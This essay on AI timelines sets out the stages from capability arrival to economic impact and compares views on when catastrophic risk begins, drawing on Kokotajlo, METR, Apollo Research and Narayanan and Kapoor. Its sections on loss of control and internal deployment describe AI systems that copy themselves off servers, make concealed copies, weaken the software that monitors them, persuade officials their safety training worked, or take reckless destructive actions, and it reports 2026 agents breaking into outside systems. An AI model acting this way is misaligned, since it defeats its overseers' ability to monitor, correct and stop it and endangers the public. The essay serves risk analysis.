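# Capability arrival, economic impact and the timing of catastrophic AI risk

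## The stages between a trained model and a changed economy

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as being able to do a research scientist's job or visibly raising the growth rate of the world economy. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to judge how soon they need protection against the worst outcomes, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that their makers cannot stop. An AI system can have a dangerous ability long before it changes the economy, even while only one company uses the system. Some forecasters therefore think the period of catastrophic risk begins when the ability first appears, while others think it begins later, once the ability has spread.

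Part of the disagreement comes from the word "progress". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the road from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) to superintelligence, mostly uses the word for capability, meaning an AI system's expected performance across a very broad set of tasks. Elsewhere, the report uses it for the passage from theoretical breakthroughs to widely available technologies. It sets aside progress in society as too hard to pin down. Estimating when a danger will arise requires a finer division, because much happens between a breakthrough and wide availability. The stages usually come in the following order.

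1. A capability exists in a trained model. Capability arrival is the time at which some AI system can first do a given thing, whoever has access to it.
2. The developer uses the model inside the company, for work or testing. This is internal deployment.
3. Chosen partners get the model in a limited release, often on terms that restrict what they may do with it.
4. Customers or the general public get it. This is public release.
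5. Rivals match it. Other companies reach the same ability, and so, after a lag, do the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control.
6. Firms, agencies and households adopt the technology and reorganise around it, a process that economists call diffusion.
7. Output, productivity, employment or growth changes by an amount that statisticians can measure. This is economic impact.

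Each stage between a trained model and a changed economy has its own date. "AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's job by 2028" and "AI will do most bookkeeping by 2028" are different forecasts, and the first could be right even if the second is badly wrong. A timeline is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster says which stage it refers to.

The order can also change. A developer that publishes its model's parameters on launch day skips the limited release and gives rivals the model at the same time as the public. Some customers test a model and use it for real work weeks before the public can. Governments and companies can return a model to an earlier stage by withdrawing it.

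### Misuse, loss of control and catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that a society might take decades to recover, or might never recover. One example is a pandemic that kills many millions of people. No natural line separates catastrophic harms from other terrible ones, and in practice AI companies work from lists of ways a disaster could happen. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from the US AI company Anthropic, covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, as well as misaligned models, which act on aims their developers did not intend. It also covers AI that automates research, with a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Automated research is on the list because it could make the other dangers arrive sooner, though it is not a harm in itself.

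Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, a small group that keeps failing at one step in growing a dangerous virus might ask a model to find the mistake. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement, describes the worry as "uplift", meaning help towards serious harm that the person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. Because uplift is measured against other sources, a company's model adds little of it once a rival's free model offers the same help, even though the public is no safer.

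Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot readily stop or reverse. A model that copied itself from its developer's servers to computers elsewhere, and kept working there after engineers shut down the original, would qualify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, but still rates the overall risk from misalignment as very low. Such actions are not loss of control if an engineer can readily reverse them, for example by restoring deleted files.

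Misuse, like loss of control, can happen without a public release. For example, a handful of executives could use an unreleased model to seize power, which would be misuse because people intend the harm. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, treats this case together with takeover by a misaligned AI. The two events look alike from outside, but differ in whether the AI serves a goal that no human has or serves a single person or small group.

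The "point of no return" has no fixed place among the seven stages. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, though he expects a drawn-out period rather than a literal day. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* points out that it could fall when a company deploys a system, when training finishes, or years earlier if things have already gone wrong with weaker systems. The visible disaster might come much later. The point of no return is the useful date for planning, but it is far harder to observe than the disaster.

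### Which stage a milestone picks out

Each of the best-known milestones in AI forecasting refers to a particular stage, often specified in a clause that readers skip. Ajeya Cotra wrote an influential 2020 report on "transformative AI", a term that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used for the systems whose risks it wanted to reduce. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described such AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Taken literally, this means that software doesn't count as transformative until it has had that impact.

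Her working definition, which Kokotajlo quotes, is instead software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, assuming people use it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, when growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2% to 3% a year, so transformative AI would have to be able to raise that to 20% or 30%. At 20% a year, an economy doubles in a little under four years.

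The assumption about use moves the milestone from the end of the sequence to near its start. Software meets the definition if it *would* have this effect, even if law, caution or habit keeps most firms from using it and growth stays at 3%. Cotra was more direct in another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, where she spoke of systems "capable of causing" the acceleration.

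Cotra's milestone can still fall later than the arrival of the capability itself, because her definition requires profitability, which depends on what the system costs. Kokotajlo notes that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and he imagines one that costs a million dollars a day to run. It might be worth that much to a political faction but to almost nobody else, so it could be dangerous without being transformative in Cotra's sense.

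Other milestones are defined by what AI systems can do, without any economic measure. Holden Karnofsky's PASTA, which he describes in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes, refers to AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, grades AI systems on their progress toward general intelligence. One of its principles, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", makes explicit which stage it measures. It argues that if a system had to be in use before it counted, legal and social obstacles, along with ethical and safety concerns, would affect a technical measurement. The argument is sound for measuring machines, but it means that a company could reach a high level on the scale with a model that no customer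 has seen, and a government could not learn from the level alone who holds the ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, builds on the scheme and again measures the cognitive abilities of AI systems.

The definitions at the far end of the sequence require observed economic growth. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest influence to remaking the world, and forecasters disagree about its speed. According to Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Those doublings correspond to annual growth of about 19% and 100%. This test can be applied only after the output figures are in. Because AI capabilities would cause this growth, a milestone that depends on it must come after those capabilities, delayed by however long firms take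 to put them to work.

A single growth curve can also yield more than one date. David Roodman's model of world output over the past ten thousand years has a median projection in which output becomes infinite in 2047. Kokotajlo calculates that growth along the same curve would already be fast enough for transformative AI in 2037. He adds that Roodman would probably not want anyone to forecast AI this way.

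### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

Several of these stages can be dated for Anthropic's "Mythos class" of models, a tier above its earlier flagship line, Opus. The dates below come from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the June launch announcement, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Mythos Preview | Anthropic opens an early version to widespread internal use |
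| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic announces a limited release to partners for cyber defence |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Public release |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Limited release to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspends access for all users |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | The US government approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government lifts its export controls |
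| 1 July | Fable 5 | Public access returns |

Mythos Preview is one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a second, newer model, with the same underlying weights but extra safeguards on Fable 5. Their successors, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and Fable 5.2, are likewise a single model under two names. Press accounts have treated Mythos Preview and the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model. For example, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that the company deemed "this model" too disruptive for general access, then released a public version of it less than three months later.

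The 105 days from internal use of Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5 are a fair measure of how long Mythos-class ability took to reach the public, but not of how long any one model took. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in late June, reports that Mythos itself had still not been released publicly after four months.

Even the 105 days apply only to some abilities. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that more than 95% of sessions never trigger this, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs as well as Mythos 5. But on cyber tasks it performs only about as well as Opus 4.8. So on 9 June the public got Mythos-class software engineering but, provided the safeguards hold, not Mythos-class hacking. Anthropic's evidence that they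 hold is encouraging but not conclusive. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a technique that switches off all the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Capability arrival, the first stage, has no row in the table because nobody can date it exactly. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be strong, so it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of that kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Such an ability exists before anyone tests for it, and the early version that staff received in February may have lacked some of the final version's abilities.

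People can also think a capability has arrived before it has. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* records that in the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with major research contributions of its own, and that these claims did not hold up on closer inspection. Dating automated AI research from those reports would have put it too early.

The length of the later gaps depends more on decisions by a few executives and officials than on technology, so forecasters have to predict what those people will do. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and states that its safety policy did not require this. The June suspension followed an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, so it restricted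 internal use as well as public access.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also launched at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. This widened the range of work on which a Mythos-class model would pay for itself, and Cotra's definition depends on that range. Adoption had begun before the public release. The payments company Stripe, an early tester, reported that Fable 5 had in one day carried out a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's account in a vendor's announcement, and one task at one firm is very far from a change in national output. But it does show that the first users were already working with the model before there was any sign of the last stage.

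A criminal gang that wanted Mythos-class help with hacking gained nothing on 24 February unless it could steal the model, and on 9 June it gained only the help that the safeguards allowed. But from the first day of internal use, Anthropic's own staff and systems were exposed to whatever the model might do. A worker whose job the model could do may notice nothing until employers have reorganised around it. Forecasters therefore have to decide which stage to date each kind of danger from.

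## The case that danger arrives with the capability

The simplest answer is to date every danger from the first stage, capability arrival. Its proponents argue that disaster becomes possible then, even if it doesn't follow at once, so safeguards planned for a later stage may come too late.

Much of the reasoning goes back to a 2020 essay by Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which argued against using economic growth to measure AI progress. He was answering people who expected the economy to give early warning of transformative AI. Some had told him, for instance, that it must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding to growth.

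### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo argues that if economic growth accelerates in the next few decades, AI capabilities will have caused it, and the acceleration will come some time after them. Fusion power, space mining or 3D printing could in principle speed up the world economy, but he thinks it unlikely that any of them will do so within twenty years. Robots might, but only after AI has become much better at seeing, moving and following instructions. He compares forecasting AI from economic output to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

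An AI-induced point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities. But the capabilities that would cost people their influence over AI need not be the ones that would raise growth, and one effect may take much longer to follow than the other. Kokotajlo makes the point in words, but it amounts to two sums:

- Date of the point of no return = arrival of the harmful capability + harm lag
- Date of faster growth = arrival of the useful capability + growth lag

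Suppose the harmful capability arrives two years after the economically useful one. If firms take five years to turn the useful capability into growth, and the harmful one takes only half a year to cause damage, the harm still comes two and a half years before the growth. The table shows this case and two variations, with years counted from the arrival of the useful capability. All the numbers are assumptions.

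| Assumptions | Faster growth | Point of no return | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful capability arrives in year 2; growth lag of 5 years, harm lag of half a year | Year 5 | Year 2.5 | Point of no return, by 2.5 years |
| As in the first row, but firms adopt faster, with a growth lag of 2 years | Year 2 | Year 2.5 | Growth, by half a year |
| As in the first row, but the harm is slow to bring about, with a harm lag of 4 years | Year 5 | Year 6 | Growth, by 1 year |

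With the lags in the first row, the harm would come first even if the harmful capability arrived up to four and a half years after the useful one. But the other two rows show that changing either lag can easily reverse the order.

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to coincide. They have to show that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the two lags are similar. The dates could also match if one set of capabilities arrived later but had a shorter lag, but that would be chance, and nobody could rely on it when planning.

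He adds that uncertainty supports his case. It does support the claim that growth is a poor guide to the point of no return. The date of each is the sum of an arrival time and a lag, and someone unsure of all four numbers has little reason to expect the two sums to be equal. But this doesn't tell us which date comes first. Uncertainty about AI progress in general doesn't help either, because if all AI research ran three years late, both dates would move by three years and the gap would stay the same. To show that the harm is likely to come first, he needs reasons to expect an early arrival or a short lag for the harm, or a long lag for growth.

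A major technology may at first lower output, productivity and employment because adopting it requires costly restructuring. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the forum LessWrong raised this point, quoting the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who describe such restructuring for technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer.

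Christiano disagrees about the growth lag. By Kokotajlo's account, he expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies will develop AI products far faster than they developed earlier technologies. They could deploy each generation, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one exists. The second row of the table shows this view. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind. The order of events depends on the length of the lag, which neither man has measured.

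### How the harm could come first

AI has to do a large share of the world's work more cheaply than people do to transform the economy, but a single system might be enough to seize power. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government joins with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's major computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, so hardly any employer would want it. But the system is good at predicting human behaviour, and it persuades the government that modest restrictions will keep it safe. The point of no return passes soon afterwards, while economic growth stays gradual enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

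Winning power may also take less time than raising economic growth. To raise growth, companies have to design and test new products and build factories, often in competition with established firms that have already paid for theirs. Hernán Cortés, by contrast, conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo admits that many wars take longer than that, but suspects that politics can move faster than war.

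An AI system with aims of its own might not need to conquer anything, since its position would improve with time once nobody was trying to stop it. It would only need to help convince the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those critics as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. This part of the argument is now dated, because by June 2026 the US government was prepared to cut off access to a leading model, so such a system would have more people to convince.

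Hoarding would lengthen the growth lag rather than shorten the harm lag. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep the best AI research off the market. The technology could accelerate growth, but it wouldn't, because ordinary firms couldn't buy it. Military and political uses would still go ahead. The growth lag would last as long as the rivalry, and an economist watching output would see nothing unusual.

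It may also be easier to destroy a civilisation than to make it grow faster. Kokotajlo writes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth. A reader objected that the states with nuclear and biological weapons programmes are also trying to make the world richer. Kokotajlo clarified that by acceleration he meant raising growth to about 9% a year or more, roughly three times the present rate.

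The clarification matters because a high bar for growth makes it easier for harm to come first. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 5%, governments would notice, but it would fall short of Kokotajlo's acceleration. The example of existing weapons supports both sides. Nuclear-armed states have been able to devastate the world for decades and have not done so, so the harm lag can be very long when those who hold a capability have strong reasons not to use it. But the danger began when states acquired the weapons, and governments needed safeguards against accidents and theft from then on, however long the lag turned out to be.

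In Kokotajlo's last main scenario, which he calls a "sonic boom", research tools improve faster than they spread. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research so much that a new generation appears every six months, but each generation takes three years to affect growth. By the time the first generation shows up in the output figures, the developers have the seventh. Even if the first was harmless, one of its successors may be able to cause a point of no return, and may do it quickly. An economist could therefore measure each system's effect correctly and still detect the danger three years late.

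These scenarios differ a good deal in plausibility, but any one of them could bring about a point of no return, whereas faster growth needs AI to succeed at many kinds of work at once. This is probably the best reason to expect harm first. Critics can object that there are far more ways to make money with AI than to ruin the world with it, so some growth should come before the first disaster. Kokotajlo replies that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then it could probably do enough to make at least one disaster possible. The 30% is a guess, and much depends on which tasks it includes. AI could take over most bookkeeping, driving and customer service without any system being able to run a coup or design a pathogen.

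He also sketches an argument that growth is a poor guide to when danger arrives, whether the important AI skills arrive together or separately. If they all arrive together, AI goes quickly from being able to do nothing important to being able to do everything, and growth comes after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, the skills that matter for growth may come before or after those that matter for danger. The first half of the argument needs more support than he gives it, because skills could improve together over fifteen years instead of arriving in a rush. Firms would then have time to adopt weak systems, and perhaps to raise growth, well before strong ones existed.

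### When growth comes first

Kokotajlo says that his arguments are not conclusive. He accepts that the point of no return could come just as growth accelerates, or years afterwards, and he counts this as support for his main claim that growth is only loosely connected to what matters. In a later comment on the essay, he went further and wrote that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, and that most of the risk from AI lies in such cases, though he gave no numerical probability.

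Kokotajlo's own examples support both sides. In one, from *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the chance to act could be lost while a superhuman system is still locked inside its developer's test environment. Nobody knows how to align it with its developers' aims, other companies are about to build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. AI may take years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to prevent that. In this example the harm lag is almost zero, and planners would have to count from capability arrival or earlier.

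In another example, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and begun to drive growth. Their abilities improve faster than methods for keeping them safe, but so many people are making money from them that governments cannot slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power. Here the chance to act disappears because the technology has spread. Anyone who timed the danger only by the arrival of an advanced capability would miss it, since the systems involved are not very advanced.

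He describes a similar problem with persuasion. AI that is good at persuading people but at little else could make politics so tribal that governments and developers no longer take warnings about AI seriously. The tools would have to reach people, so this harm depends on some diffusion, though not on a noticeable change in economic output.

### European conquest and the industrial revolution

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held forts and harbours along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet on the figures he uses, world output in 1700 was still on about the same trend as in antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He concludes that a point of no return had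 passed by 1700, in the sense that people outside Europe could no longer do much to change who would dominate the world.

Christiano described a slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo argues that if this is right, the equivalent of the colonial conquests should come early, before growth has visibly changed.

Christiano himself raised the objection that growth in Europe was already exceptional by 1700. Before industrialisation, higher output mostly went into supporting more people, so historians can use population as a rough substitute for missing output figures. The population of what is now the United Kingdom rose from about 2 million in the year 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500 and 8.6 million in 1700. Its yearly growth rate roughly tripled after 1500, from about 0.13% to 0.39%. World population growth doubled over the same period, from 0.09%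 to 0.18% a year, though the world figures are much less certain. On this reading, growth in the leading countries was accelerating during the conquests, and an attentive observer could have seen it.

Some economic historians support the objection. In an article that the economist DeLong (2026) reposted, Broadberry and Gupta describe Britain as a "high productivity" economy early on, with large sectors in trade, banking, insurance and manufacturing. They reject the idea that this was simply a side effect of American silver. If they are right, Britain's economic lead could have come before its empire. But the dates are disputed. Broadberry, Guan and Li estimate that north-west Europe pulled ahead of China in income per person in the early eighteenth century. *China's GDP*, a comment on their work, finds a serious error in their estimates for the government sector and argues that the divergence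 may go back to the sixteenth century. Because these dates are two hundred years apart, nobody can be confident that conquest came a century or so before growth.

Kokotajlo conceded that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, because an acceleration should show up there first. But he had picked 1700 as the date when the change became visible, and he claimed that the point of no return had passed before then. He argued that until about 1700, a reasonable observer could have attributed the faster growth to recovery from earlier disasters or to noise. Christiano replied that even before 1500, growth had been too fast for too many centuries to dismiss this way. By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo thought the precedent was weaker evidence than he had believed for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

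That concession was right, but the date is also a problem. In 1700 the Mughal and Qing empires still governed most of the people of India and China, and the British East India Company didn't win the battle that gave it control of Bengal until 1757. If the point of no return for Asia fell then or later, it came after British growth had risen. The Americas fit his account better, though epidemics explain much of the conquerors' success there. The precedent shows that a few states can take a great deal of power while world output barely grows, but not that they can do so before growth rises at home. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

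### Danger before public release

Kokotajlo compares harm with growth, the last stage. For companies and regulators, a more immediate question is whether harm can come before public release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that it can. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it said its own earlier work, like other efforts, had focused on testing shortly before release.

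METR argues that a company can endanger outsiders merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. Testing before release is better suited to cars, toys and medicines, because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, and an untested car hurts nobody on the road while it stays in the factory.

Theft is the clearest case. Criminals or a foreign state could copy a model's parameters, or steal the methods behind it and build their own. A company can stop misuse by customers and staff by withdrawing their access to the model, but this doesn't protect the stored parameters from thieves. METR therefore regards training a model as much harder to reverse than deploying one, because the risk of theft begins as soon as the parameters exist, unless security is strong. Testing for dangerous abilities the week before launch does almost nothing to reduce this risk, because a thief could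 have taken the model months earlier.

Employees could use the model for ideological or practical ends without stealing it, and METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret what to do with a very powerful system. If the company tests the model only after staff have begun to use it, it will be too late to prevent this.

Finally, METR worries that a model might pursue goals nobody intended. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) could sabotage research, copy its own parameters to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. It could do some of this during training, before there is a finished model to test.

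METR compares AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and with developers of nuclear technology, who need strong security long before anyone deploys anything. It asks companies to forecast their next models' capabilities and not to build models that their safeguards cannot handle. At the very least, they should test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. They should also secure existing models before training stronger ones, monitor how staff and AI agents use them, and tell the public how they make these decisions, with better protection for whistleblowers. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview partly met the recommendation to test before internal use, but it did not cover everything the model could help an attacker do.

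METR wants companies to keep testing models before release, which it considers necessary to guard against misuse by customers. It also concedes that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. Its case rests on what could happen. METR wrote before the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems, and it put no probabilities on any of the three dangers. A theft would not cause a catastrophe by itself, because the thieves would still need computers, skills and often materials. METR establishes that the harm lag can start before release, but not how long it lasts, which will differ between a thief, an employee and the model itself.

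### The most advanced systems start inside the company

All this matters more if the models companies keep to themselves are advanced rather than weak or unfinished. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies are likely to use their most advanced systems internally first, and may never release some of them.

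Companies have two strong motives to keep their most capable AI systems for internal use. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that could do their work might be worth more to its developer than to any customer. And if the first company to reach AGI stands to take most of the market, releasing a model early would help rivals catch up. As AI systems take over more AI research, each could help build a better successor, which the company would also use internally.

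Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. Developers' employees do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and are not available to the public. An employee who can also change a system's standing instructions could order it to always act in that employee's interest. Stix and colleagues point out that companies have weaker commercial reasons to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers. They acknowledge that outsiders know very little about internal practice, so much of this is inference.

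A model's permissions may matter even more than its refusals. A model that helps build its successor needs computing power and access to the company's code, and it might be able to change the training process or the software that monitors it. In the loss-of-control scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, a system with hidden aims does good work at first, so its developers give it more resources and autonomy. It uses them to make concealed copies of itself and weaken the monitoring. By the time anyone notices, it may be running throughout the company. Customers and the wider economy are not involved until the end.

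In their other scenario, the danger comes from people. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and use it to gather power without anyone outside knowing. A coup that relied on AI workers would need far fewer conspirators than a traditional one, so there would be fewer people who might refuse or talk.

Stix and colleagues use a rough calculation to show how little time outsiders might have. They assume, without measuring it, that AI researchers would speed up improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third each year, and in their calculation this yearly gain rises from threefold to ninefold. A ninefold gain is two normal years of progress, so the company would make a normal year's progress in six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles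 the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year and a normal year's progress every four months. More importantly, gains from software need no new data centres, so people outside the company could lack one of the few signs they might otherwise watch for.

The evidence for internal use before release was thin in April 2025, by the report's own account, but it was consistent. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. According to an Anthropic employee, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. In 2026, the Mythos models were also used internally before release.

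The prediction that companies will increasingly keep their best models internal has less support. The public waited 105 days for a Mythos-class model, less time than for GPT-4, and a company that sells access to its models loses revenue every month it holds one back. But even a short period of internal use can be dangerous, because a model that can rewrite the software monitoring it could do the damage in the first week.

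## The case that danger depends on spread and on society's defences

Some writers who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come later than capability arrival, from models in use rather than unreleased ones. One group argues that a capable model does little harm until people use it, and that society can do a great deal to limit the harm when they do. Another group fears wide adoption itself, because people could lose influence over institutions that no longer need them.

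### From invention to diffusion

The best-known case for a later date is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They expect the same of AI, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly.

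They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into three stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, innovation is developing products that use them, and diffusion is the widespread adoption of those products. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, gives an example from law. A new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool.

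In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan split diffusion into two stages, early adoption and adaptation, and gave an example and a measure for each.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps its users | Systems that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
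| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn new tools |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

The electrification of factories shows why the last stage can take so long. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely affected productivity figures. Owners who electrified their factories gained little until they redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

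Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and insurers to remain slow to adopt complex AI because errors like this are hard to catch in advance.

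The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy anything. But in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT users first got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% used them on any given day.

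The AI Futures Project has a better argument about early users. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using AI and lightly regulated, so their staff can start using a new model at once. If these three groups can bring about a catastrophe, caution in hospitals and law firms would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not answer the point about armed forces. They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

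### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this has to end in a loss of control. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. On their account, people would lose control only if a capable system gained a great deal of power and then used it against human interests.

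People who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about keeping power from a sufficiently capable system. They therefore work on alignment, trying to ensure that a powerful system doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the system from gaining power. Even an operator who doesn't trust the system's aims can limit its access to the files and tools its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install cut-offs that automatically stop it at a set limit.

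Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary adoption to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it an important job. A system that only pretended to behave well might not be caught this way, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

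This is why they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 was given about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is poor because astronomers were measuring a path that was already fixed, whereas the danger from AI depends partly on what developers build and how much access they give it.

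In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor state that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society can worry less about the speed of development. This argument depends heavily on what counts as deployment. A model new to internal use has no record of good behaviour in lower-stakes work, and the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were still being tested. Restricted access and monitoring may be the right remedies, but a company needs them before it starts testing, much earlier than a focus on customers would suggest.

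### Misuse and the slow process of adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow diffusion concerns labour markets. Before AI can replace many workers, companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, which takes time. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made clear that they don't take slow diffusion as a general reassurance about AI.

Their argument about misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. An attacker, they write, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal gang doesn't need a regulator's approval, and it may not need a reliable tool either, since one success in fifty attempts could be enough.

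The 2025 guide had already described the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and had said that a reader could coherently accept one without the other. That separation limits what a forecaster can take from their work. Attackers can misuse a capability once they get hold of it, whether through a public release, an open-weight model or theft, without waiting for firms to reorganise.

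Defenders often have to wait. A hospital that wants to protect itself with AI has to find the money, train or hire someone to run the tool, and install fixes without interrupting care. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are poorly defended and at real risk. The slow adoption that protects workers from sudden job losses can therefore prolong the time in which attackers have the better tools. Kapoor and Narayanan do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from combining their two arguments.

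### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse is resilience, society's capacity to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. They call the main alternative nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences for developers, export controls and bans on open-weight models.

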